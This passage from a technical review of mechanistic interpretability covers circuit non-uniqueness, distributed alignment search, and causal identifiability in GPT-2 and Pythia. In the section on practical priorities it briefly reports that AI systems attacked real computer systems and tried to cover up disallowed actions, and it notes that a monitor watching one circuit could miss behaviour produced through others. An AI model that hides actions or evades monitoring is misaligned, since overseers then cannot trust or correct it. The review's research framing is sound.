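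They also searched for circuits without any of the three edges, and found none with an accuracy above 80% on the full task. But they found small, accurate circuits when they split the prompts by the order of the names. In one group, the first person named is the giver, such as John in a prompt that begins "John and Mary", so the answer is always the second name. In the other group, it is always the first. This split makes the task easier because a circuit could succeed on either group by choosing the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name is repeated. The new circuits therefore don't show that GPT-2 has another way to do the full task.

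The three-edge circuit probably doesn't work the way the intact model does. It has no edges into the head's queries or keys, so the head's attention pattern can't depend on the prompt. The first MLP layer processes each position separately, so no part of the circuit compares one name with another. The head may lower the score of every name it reads, which would lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's score once. The circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 instead detects the repeated name.

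### Why different edges can have the same effect

Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that superposition should lead to several circuits for one behaviour, because the effects of many edges add up in the same space and different sets of edges can have the same total. For example, if four edges raise a score by 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first and last together have the same effect as the middle two.

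To generalise this, they assume that each edge changes the model's output scores by a fixed amount on each prompt, and that these changes add up. Suppose a circuit keeps s of the model's E edges, and its effect on all the prompts consists of D numbers. If we round each number to one of K values, there are at most K^D possible results. Two circuits must therefore have the same rounded effect whenever

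```
(number of ways to choose s edges from E)  >  K^D
```

A stricter version of this inequality guarantees that two of these circuits also have little overlap. If the model's preferred answer leads by a large enough margin, the small differences hidden by rounding can't change that answer.

The guarantee covers only a limited number of prompts. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and MLP layer, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and 2¹⁵⁶ (about 10⁴⁷) subsets of edges. Even if K = 10 is precise enough, the inequality can hold for at most 46 numbers, such as the scores of two names on 23 prompts. The full graph has far more subsets, but the assumption that effects add up is harder to defend there, since the circuits in the experiments leave out about 96% of the edges.

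The counting argument also shows only that two circuits agree, which they could do by failing in the same way. Chen and colleagues separately assume that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's, so the theorem doesn't prove that even one small circuit can do the task. Their searches provide the evidence that several can.

### When different circuits share a mechanism

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, after which the model should predict the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts per condition in five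 Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave them 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 36.6% between bands and 38.5% within a band. The gap ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points across the five models and was statistically reliable in each. Two circuits for the same band would therefore differ almost as much as a circuit for rare words and one for common words. Finding that most edges differ between a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit would not be enough to show that the model copies rare words in a different way.

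The researchers then tested whether the edges found in only one band were specialised for it. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges unique to one band, and measured the change in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges instead raised accuracy by only 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

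In every model above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three conditions could also close almost the entire gap between the common edges and a full circuit. The edges unique to one band therefore seem to substitute for these more widely shared ones. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

A result like this is informative only if the same tests can detect mechanisms that differ. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule overlapped by 79%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on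 the other.

These experiments treat each head as a unit, so they could miss differences in the features a head uses. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues found such differences in 2026 when they traced the indirect-object task one prompt at a time. The circuits fell into families that depended on the prompt's wording, and the same head could carry different internal signals while keeping its general role. This is a serious problem for identifying structure first, because different edges can carry out the same computation and the same head can take part in different computations.

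### How scoring by component hides edges

Differences between edges are easy to miss because most studies score circuits by *source component*. If a circuit contains at least one edge leaving a component, the test keeps every edge leaving it. Suppose one circuit contains A → B and another contains A → C. Both tests keep both edges, so the two circuits become identical.

This kind of scoring also makes incomplete circuits look accurate. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges common to all conditions, the largest Pythia model was about 12% accurate. Keeping every edge leaving the same components raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. Scoring by component would also make Chen and colleagues' two indirect-object circuits harder to tell apart, because the circuits share most of their components.

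### Sufficient, necessary and used

Chen and colleagues' circuits can do the task when every other edge is set to zero, which never happens in normal use. Training the masks gives the search a lot of freedom to find edges that work under this condition, so the resulting circuit may produce the behaviour in a different way from the intact model.

The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit show how one behaviour could have more than one circuit. For example, head A1 might normally move the name to the output, while head A2 stays inactive unless A1 fails.

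| Question | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it sufficient when the other is off? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it necessary when the other is available? | No | No |
| Does the model use it in an ordinary run? | Yes | No |

Tests of sufficiency and necessity give the same results for both heads, so they can't show which one the model uses. A researcher would also have to look at a run without intervention, for example by measuring how much each head's output adds to the correct name's score.

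Chen and colleagues reject this explanation for their own circuits. They argue that the alternatives are already active in ordinary runs, rather than being only backups. But the full model's accuracy stays high when one edge is removed, which would fit either account. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for finding different circuits: the search may be unstable, several small subgraphs may pass the same test, or the model may have several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two and are only consistent with the third. They suggest that showing that independent pathways exist would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

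Two circuits can also both seem necessary because they share a few edges. When Chen and colleagues removed either of their two circuits and ran only the remaining edges, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, so the second should still have worked if the two were fully independent. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the thousands of other remaining edges interfere with the second circuit.

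If the shared edges are essential, a circuit could pass both tests because it contains them, even if many of its other edges are irrelevant. It would be sufficient for the behaviour, and removing it would destroy the behaviour. Similarly, removing Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases, even though the circuits differed in many of their edges. These tests support the circuit as a whole but provide little evidence about any particular edge.

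### Whether stricter tests leave one circuit

Choosing the smallest circuit would remove the irrelevant edges, but which circuit is smallest depends on how accurate it has to be. In GPT-2, three edges are enough at an 85% accuracy threshold but not at 90%. The smallest circuit may also be a shortcut that the intact model doesn't use, as the three-edge circuit seems to be. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparse circuits still left more than one explanation in their networks. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

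Another approach is to test the rest of the network as well as the circuit. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes four such tests, each of which swaps activations between a clean run and a corrupted run.

| Test | Intervention | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Put the circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run | The behaviour returns |
| Necessity | Put the circuit's corrupted activations into the clean run | The behaviour disappears |
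| Completeness | Put everything else's clean activations into the corrupted run | The behaviour doesn't return |
| Independence | Put everything else's corrupted activations into the clean run | The behaviour remains |

In the XOR network, the completeness and independence tests narrowed the candidates to one set of neurons, but none of the four tests determined which connections between those neurons to keep.

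Repeating the search can at least show which edges are stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping only the edges found in most of them. In their largest model, keeping the edges found in at least three of the five conditions raised the overlap between circuits from 37% to 66%. However, a majority vote could hide real redundancy. If each search is equally likely to return A1 or A2, one of them will appear in at least two of three searches, and the final circuit will omit the other.

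### Whether prediction and control need a unique circuit

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation helps people predict or control a network. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. In a similar dispute in interpretability, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some interventions may work by activating dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the model normally behaves. Wu and colleagues replied that explanations based on such interventions can still be useful for prediction and control.

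This reply works for questions to which all the candidate explanations give the same answer. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, but two circuits with different edges may not. If a researcher wants to know whether cutting an edge will damage GPT-2's performance on the indirect-object task, and only one of the two circuits contains that edge, only that circuit gives a reason to expect damage. The researcher can find out by cutting the edge in the intact model, but the answer then comes from the experiment and not from either circuit. Someone who monitors one circuit for signs of a behaviour could also miss it if the model can produce the behaviour through other edges.

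Some large interpretability teams now put more weight on practical results. Anthropic's team once focused on a long-term effort to understand models' mechanisms fully, but it now gives more priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

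Lindsey's reasons are mainly practical. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so they are harder to monitor from their text alone. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and people need to know why. The change reflects what one team considers most useful and isn't evidence about how many circuits a model has.

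Even this practical work sometimes requires knowing which mechanism a model used. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what drove its decision. Finding a circuit that could have produced the same action would not answer either question unless the model used that circuit then.

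## Whether causal abstraction can confirm a structure without assuming how features are encoded

Researchers who search for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards often end up with several candidates. They can instead propose an algorithm and test whether the network implements it. The algorithm already has a graph, because it computes some of its variables from others. *Causal abstraction*, a formal standard for such tests, requires that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. If the test worked regardless of how the network encodes those variables, researchers could confirm a structure without knowing anything about its features.

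### Swapping one variable

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with the *hierarchical equality task*. The input consists of two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

```
B1 = whether x1 equals x2
B2 = whether x3 equals x4
answer: yes if B1 equals B2, otherwise no
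```

Suppose each object is 0 or 1, and a small network solves the task as follows (a simplified version of their example):

```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)        h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)        h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)
y  = |h1 + h2 − h3 − h4|    answer: yes if y = 0
```

A researcher proposes that h1 and h2 together encode B1, which is true when the two are equal, and that h3 and h4 encode B2 in the same way. To test this, the researcher copies B1 from a source run into a base run, in both the network and the algorithm. This kind of activation patching is called an *interchange intervention*.

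| Run | Input | B1, B2 | Algorithm | h1, h2, h3, h4 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | true, false | no | 0, 0, 0, 1 | no |
| Source | 0, 1, 0, 0 | false, true | no | 0, 1, 0, 0 | no |
| Base with the source's B1 | – | false, false | yes | 0, 1, 0, 1 | yes |

Both original runs output "no", so the swap can't have copied the "yes" from either. A wrong proposal can fail this test. If the researcher had assigned h1 and h3 to B1, the swap would leave the base activations at 0, 0, 0, 1, and the network would still output "no".

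*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. The algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if each variable has its own group of neurons, the groups don't overlap, and all corresponding interventions have matching effects. The groups are essential to this definition because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, matching effects alone don't determine where the network represents each variable.

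### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate neurons. Suppose one neuron stores b1 + b2 and another stores b1 − b2. Replacing either neuron's value changes both variables, so the swap can't change one variable alone, even though the layer encodes both. In earlier work, Geiger and other collaborators found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables in a network trained on the equality task, but they did find the algorithm after rotating a layer's axes.

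An *alignment map* φ performs this translation. It is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which belong to each variable. To swap a variable, the researcher applies φ to the layer's activations from both runs, copies the variable's coordinates from one to the other, applies the inverse of φ, and lets the network continue.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the map by training:

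1. Choose a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.
2. Pick base and source inputs, and work out the algorithm's answer after a swap.
3. Make the same swap in the network, using the current φ.
4. Adjust φ by gradient descent to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's, without changing the network's weights.
5. After training, measure IIA on swaps that weren't used in training.

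DAS compares only the final answers. Its original version also restricts φ to rotations and reflections, and the case for DAS depends heavily on this restriction.

### A map that does the algorithm's work

Geiger and his coauthors describe a circuit that shows what can happen without the restriction. One part, D1, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. Nothing uses D1, and no part records whether the second pair matches.

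The algorithm with B1 and B2 still passes the test if φ is

```
B1 = D1        B2 = whether D1 equals D2
```

For the base input in the table, D1 is true and D2 is false, so B2 is false. Copying B1 from the source makes B1 false as well. The inverse of φ then translates B1 and B2 back into D1 and D2. D1 is false, and "D1 equals D2" must also be false, so D2 is true and the circuit answers yes. The same reasoning works for every swap, so IIA is 100%.

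But the inverse of φ compared B1 and B2, since the circuit only copied D2 to the output. The two descriptions also have different graphs, because B1 affects the answer and D1 does not. The graph a researcher can confirm therefore depends on which maps are permitted.

### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If φ can be any invertible function on each layer, every algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to every network that meets five assumptions:

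- **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be listed, as all texts and all digital images can.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- **Reachable answers.** In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the rest of the network prefer it to all others.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
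- **Correct behaviour.** The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

The theorem covers swaps of values that come from real inputs, including runs with earlier swaps. These are the swaps that DAS uses.

The proof builds φ one layer at a time. Since the inputs are countable, only countably many activations can occur in a layer before anyone intervenes there. A coordinate can take uncountably many real values, so φ can give each of these activations a different value in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole activation, which determines every variable the algorithm has computed so far.

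A swap combines serial numbers from different runs, so it can produce a combination that φ hasn't yet assigned to any activation. The algorithm specifies an answer for this combination. By the third assumption, some activation leads to that answer with a clear margin, and since the network is continuous, all activations close enough to it lead to the same answer. That gives uncountably many choices for countably many combinations, so the inverse of φ can send each combination to its own unused activation that leads to the right answer.

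The resulting map is an infinite lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. A perfect match therefore provides no evidence for one graph over another. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for each of their small networks, but here every algorithm that solves the task and fits in the network remains possible. Nonlinear ICA fails for a similar reason when the mixing can be any invertible function.

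### Perfect scores on untrained models

A map can exist without being learnable, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They compared three types of map on the equality task: one that used the neurons as they are, a linear map restricted to rotations and reflections, and a *reversible network*, which is a nonlinear network that can be run backwards exactly. The network they studied had three layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99% accurate.

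With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm with B1 and B2 fell substantially in the third layer, but with the reversible network it was nearly perfect in every layer. The drop therefore depended on the type of map, and is not enough to conclude that the two variables are no longer available in that layer as separate quantities. The most complex maps also reached over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

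They found one exception, an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. It stayed near 50% with all three types of map. The reversible network could fit this algorithm almost perfectly on 1,000 training examples, but not on 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the network probably lacked the capacity for such a complex map. Geiger and colleagues cite this difficulty as evidence that such maps are hard to learn, but it didn't arise with the other two algorithms in the experiment.

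For the indirect-object task, the proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The researchers tried to align it with the middle layer of Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every model size even when the weights were random. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task, though less accurately than before training.

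These models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. But every test includes a swap, through which the map can correct the model's answer. It can do so because an untrained transformer still preserves information about its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that with random real-valued weights, different inputs almost surely produce different activations in every layer.

### A weaker assumption than a dictionary

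Researchers can therefore test a proposed graph only after limiting how the network may encode its variables. This is an assumption about features, but it demands much less than a dictionary. When φ is a rotation, a swap has the form

```
new activation = base + P (source − base)
```

where P projects onto the subspace that holds the variable. P is the same whichever axes one chooses inside that subspace. If B1 has eight of a layer's 16 dimensions, DAS has to find those eight dimensions as a whole, but it doesn't have to find any particular direction within them. It also doesn't require sparse activations, or an account of what else the layer represents.

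In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher has to name the variables before the test begins. DAS checks a proposed graph together with the proposed meaning of its nodes, so it doesn't establish the structure before the features.

Limiting φ to linear maps also means DAS can miss variables that are encoded nonlinearly. Geiger and his coauthors cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. If a symbol appears twice, both copies lie along the same line, so no rotation can put them in separate coordinates. They knew of no nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained language model. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives more weight to the evidence for more complex representations and recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail.

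### Generalisation to new inputs

The most direct reply to the theorem is that it doesn't guarantee a map will work on inputs it wasn't built for. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. In their main language-model experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names could have appeared in training. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still reached perfect IIA, and the linear map did reasonably well.

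This is good evidence that generalisation can separate at least some spurious alignments from better ones. But it doesn't show that the trained model uses the proposed algorithm, because a complex map could also generalise if the map itself computes part of the algorithm. In the circuit with D1 and D2, for example, φ works for every possible input.

Simple maps can also be informative when complex ones aren't. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the indirect-object task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, so its score couldn't be used to tell when the model learned the task. The linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear encoding, but they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than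 the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may perform part of the task itself.

Researchers had a similar debate about *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable instead of reading it from the network. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but they never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

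Geiger and his coauthors accept the theorem's conclusion and separate implementation from explanation. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some invertible map makes the interventions match, because people can then use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they don't think every implementation explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs.

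Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this with B1 and B2. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the same algorithm to work for arrows. If it doesn't, the child's intermediate state represented sameness only for certain objects. Geiger and his coauthors cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that these variables helped predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two numbers, a variant might use Turkish lira instead.

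On this account, the better class of maps, linear or nonlinear, is the one whose algorithms predict more. The choice between them is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks and tasks.

A stricter test would require the intermediate steps to match as well as the final answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines a faithful explanation as one whose intermediate values closely match the model's activations at each layer. But the explanation's values are often symbols such as "true", and comparing them with activations requires a rule for translating between them. If that rule can be any function, the same problem arises.

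### Dormant pathways

Even linear maps can mislead, because swapping a subspace may activate one of the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues warned about. The effect is easiest to see in a layer with three coordinates:

```
c = the variable, 0 or 1
d = a copy of the variable that nothing reads
n = a dormant coordinate, always 0 in ordinary runs

output = c + 2n
```

In ordinary runs, the network computes its output from c alone. Suppose we rotate the axes of d and n by 45 degrees and swap the coordinate along their sum. If the variable's base value is 0 and its source value is 1, the swap adds ½ to both d and n. The output becomes 0 + 2 × ½ = 1, as if the variable had changed. Swapping from 1 to 0 subtracts ½ from both, so the output becomes 1 − 2 × ½ = 0.

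This direction therefore has perfect IIA, just like c, although the network never uses it in ordinary runs. The d part carries information about the variable, and the n part can affect the output. Swapping either part alone changes nothing, since d has no effect on the output and n is 0 in both runs. A researcher can expose the problem by swapping only the part of the direction that later components read, which removes the effect here but would preserve it for c.

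Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the interventions, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The dispute is partly about which question to ask. In the example, swapping the combined direction does control the output, so both directions are correct if the question is which intervention produces a given answer. But a claim about the network's own circuit needs to identify which coordinate carried the variable in an ordinary run, and only c did.

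*Parasite Features* reports a broader version of the problem, in which linear maps can join features that are causally unrelated in the model and make the combination imitate a proposed variable. In one grammar task, combining a rotation with another linear transformation let the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone are less prone to this but failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps. Restricting φ to linear functions rules out the lookup table in the proof but doesn't ensure that the model uses the pathway found.

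### Comparing two models without naming the algorithm

Researchers may be able to learn something about an algorithm without stating it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an interpretation without specifying it. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

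They can't list every such network, so they create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit. These changes should leave the interpretation intact. They then measure the distance between two networks by how well a linear function of either one's activations predicts the other's. In each round, they ask whether each model is at least as close to a variant of itself as to the other model, and award one point for each yes. If s is the total number of points after n rounds, the score, called *congruity*, is

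```
congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|
```

If the models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which averages one point per round and gives a congruity of 1. If their interpretations differ, each model should always be closer to its own variant, which gives two points per round and a congruity of 0. A total of 18 points in ten rounds gives a congruity of 0.2.

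A high score can also be misleading. If the first model's variants are all very similar and the second's vary widely, the first model might earn a point in every round and the second in none. The average would again be one point per round, even if the models worked differently.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score seems to reflect how different two algorithms are.

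Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 share a circuit, while Pythia models share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva don't know why two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high.

A third experiment compared tasks instead of models. For GPT-2, predicting the next word had a congruity of 0.48 with naming a word's part of speech. The score was significantly higher for predicting closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend largely on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions, which often depend on meaning.

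### What equivalence still assumes

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect the distance d between two models' activations to the distance between their interpretations (notation simplified):

```
interpretation distance  ≤  κ₁ + κ₂ + d + error terms

interpretation distance  ≥  (d − error terms) / (L + 1)
```

Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure how widely the implementations of each interpretation can vary, and L limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the activations. The error terms cover differences between the models' outputs and departures from the theory's assumptions. One assumption is that each layer's activations are close to a linear function of the model's output, and vice versa, which is demanding for early layers. Another is that differences between circuits are visible in the activations.

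If d is large and the error terms are small, the second bound shows that the interpretations differ. A small d shows similarity only if κ₁ and κ₂ are also small, which again depends on the alignment maps. Sun and Toneva point out that if any map is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that the set of implementations is as large as possible, so the first bound gives almost no information.

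The method also requires researchers to know the circuit in advance, because they must know which components lie outside it to create variants of a language model. Two searches for the circuit behind the same behaviour can give different answers.

Congruity is also unaffected by differences in how two models arrange the same information. For example, d is zero between a network that stores fur and wings separately and one that stores their sum and difference, even though their edges to the labels differ. Equivalence can hold even if no one has identified the features, but it doesn't supply a graph. Sun and Toneva's results suggest that Pythia-2.8B and the much smaller Pythia-160M do the indirect-object task in the same way. If so, researchers could study only the smaller model, but they would still have to work out how it does the task.

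## Whether the theorems apply inside a trained network

If features are the hidden variables and activations are the observations, a trained network violates several assumptions of the theorems about hidden causal graphs. But researchers can read the network's weights and rerun it as often as they like, and the theorems don't use this access.

### Assumptions that a network breaks

Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem requires the observed variables to determine the hidden ones, so there can't be more hidden variables than observed ones. Superposition violates this requirement. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as a linear map from n features to fewer than n numbers. Under any such map, different sets of feature strengths can produce the same activation, as in the dictionary with three directions in a plane.

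Sparsity can rule out most of the combinations that collide in this way, but the theorem's proof doesn't use sparsity. A researcher could instead choose prompts in which only a few features vary. If only four vary, a layer with hundreds of dimensions has room for all of them, but the graph would cover only those four.

Jiang and Aragam's theorem doesn't need invertible mixing, but it doesn't hold when the mixing is dense. A feature direction in the residual stream generally has non-zero entries in most coordinates, so a network is likely to violate this theorem's assumptions too.

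Many of the proofs also rely on independent noise in each hidden variable. Jin and Syrgkanis recover the noise terms before anything else. A network's forward pass has no noise, because the input fixes every activation. If, for example, z₂ = 2z₁ on every prompt, the activation z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ equals z₁(f₁ + 2f₂), so only the combined direction f₁ + 2f₂ can be recovered from the data, not f₁ or f₂ separately.

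Differences between prompts could serve as the noise. If a graph includes only some of the features, the omitted ones make z₂ vary even when z₁ stays the same. But an omitted feature often influences several of the included ones, which makes their noise terms dependent. Adding it to the graph removes that dependence but leaves less noise. Once the graph includes every feature, the only remaining variation comes from the words of the prompt, which are far from independent.

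Some theorems also use interventions on single variables, which Jin and Syrgkanis call unrealistic because the variables are unknown. Researchers can write any vector they like into a layer of a network, but they have to know which one to write. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and feature 1 has the direction (1, 0). If feature 2 has the direction (0, 1), then feature 1 has strength 3, and switching it off leaves (0, 1). If feature 2 has the direction (1, 1), then feature 1 has strength 2, and switching it off leaves (1, 1). Setting one feature to a fixed value, which is called a hard intervention, can therefore require knowing the directions of the others. Adding a fixed amount along (1, 0) requires knowing only that direction, but it doesn't change how the feature depends on its parents.

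Natural features are also correlated. Nonlinear ICA assumes that they are independent, at least for each value of an auxiliary variable. The theorems about hidden graphs allow dependence but assume it comes from arrows among the hidden variables. If one layer has a feature for rain and another for umbrellas, they will often be active on the same texts, but two features at the same position in the same layer can't directly influence each other. A method given only the activations might still draw an arrow between them. That arrow would reflect how people write about the weather, and the network might have no corresponding connection.

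This problem affects attempts to apply causal representation learning directly to language models. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) models how concepts influence one another over time and within a single time step. The method recovered the hidden structure in synthetic data and found interpretable patterns in real activations. But the paper leaves to future work how concepts change across layers, which is what a circuit describes.

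### What access to the network adds

The order of the layers determines the direction of many edges, including the isolated edges that Jiang and Aragam's theorem leaves undirected. If the network computes H1, H2 and H3 in layers 2, 5 and 9, only one of the three possible orientations of the chain H1–H2–H3 runs forward. Using layer order this way requires knowing where each feature was computed, because the residual stream carries features forward and a late layer's dictionary may include features from much earlier layers.

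Researchers can also run the same prompt twice with a single change, whereas biologists usually can't measure the same cell with and without an intervention. In a network without noise, any difference between the two runs must come from the change. The determinism that undermines the proofs therefore makes experiments more informative. If changing the rain feature in one layer has no effect on an umbrella feature in a later layer, the first doesn't influence the second on that prompt, however strongly they are correlated. But researchers need to know the directions of both features to run this experiment.

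Some theorems use pairs of observations that share part of their hidden variables. Jin and Syrgkanis consider such data hard to acquire because it requires direct control over those variables. Changing one word in a prompt easily produces a pair, though one word may change many features. Researchers can also collect far more samples from text than most experiments provide, which reduces sampling error.

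| Ambiguity | What access to the network adds | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an isolated edge | Order of the layers | Nothing, if researchers know where the network computes each feature |
| Direct influence or common cause | Reruns with one change | Nothing for whole components on the tested prompts; for features, which directions to change |
| Blend of a feature with a surrounding parent | Exact weights | The amount of blending |
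| Choice of axes within a layer | Exact weights and unlimited interventions | Which axes are the features |

The blending persists because the residual stream can carry a feature and its parent at the same time, so changing the parent's direction can compensate for the blend, as in the linear theorem.

Even every possible experiment would leave the choice of axes open. Suppose researchers could set one layer to every possible activation and record the next layer's response. They would know the function between the two layers completely. But this function is the same whether they describe the layer with "cat" and "car" axes or with their sum and difference. Song argues in *Understanding Language Models 1* that sparsity is what lets researchers prefer one set of axes over infinitely many alternatives. That preference is an assumption that more interventions can't replace.

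### Prompt distributions as environments

Jin and Syrgkanis's theorem requires several environments rather than interventions on single features, and different collections of prompts might serve as these environments. The network's weights stay the same across collections, so a feature can keep the same direction in all of them, which makes one of the theorem's requirements easy to meet.

The theorems require the strengths of the edges between features to change across environments. Replacing some English text with French text changes how often features are active, but it may leave the effect of one feature on another unchanged. That would resemble the case where environments change only the noise. In that case, the data don't determine even which variables are upstream of which.

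Attention could provide the necessary variation, because the effect of a feature at one word on a feature at a later word depends on how strongly a head attends to the first word. But the effects have to vary separately. Suppose one head carries two features from the same word, with weights 1 and 2 before attention scales them. If its attention to that word is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three environments, the pairs of edge weights are

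```
one head:     (0.2, 0.4)   (0.5, 1.0)   (0.8, 1.6)
two heads:    (0.2, 0.4)   (0.5, 1.6)   (0.8, 0.6)
```

The pairs in the first row lie on a line, so they violate the theorem's assumption about varying weights. In the second row, a separate head carries the second feature, with attention of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, and the pairs no longer lie on a line.

The linear theorem also assumes that each edge has one fixed weight within an environment. Attention usually varies from prompt to prompt, so each environment would have to contain only very similar prompts, perhaps from one template. The theorem also requires at least as many environments as hidden variables, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would need at least 16,384 environments. Finally, every edge must be present in every environment, but a feature for French text may never be active in a collection of English code.

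Researchers could also create environments by scaling the outputs of attention heads. This would change the edges that run through those heads without requiring any feature directions, though large changes could give later layers inputs outside their normal range. The problems with noise and superposition would remain.

### What observations and interventions can support

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to match claims about networks with evidence. The hierarchy runs from observations to interventions to counterfactuals, and evidence at one level isn't enough for claims at a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses some harmful requests.

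| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: an activation predicts refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activation changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: on one jailbroken prompt, a particular change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked on that run | It would work on other prompts |

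By this standard, SAE training provides observational evidence for a sparse set of directions, and circuit discovery provides interventional evidence that ablating some components changes behaviour on the tested prompts. Neither method shows that the directions or circuit it finds are the only ones.

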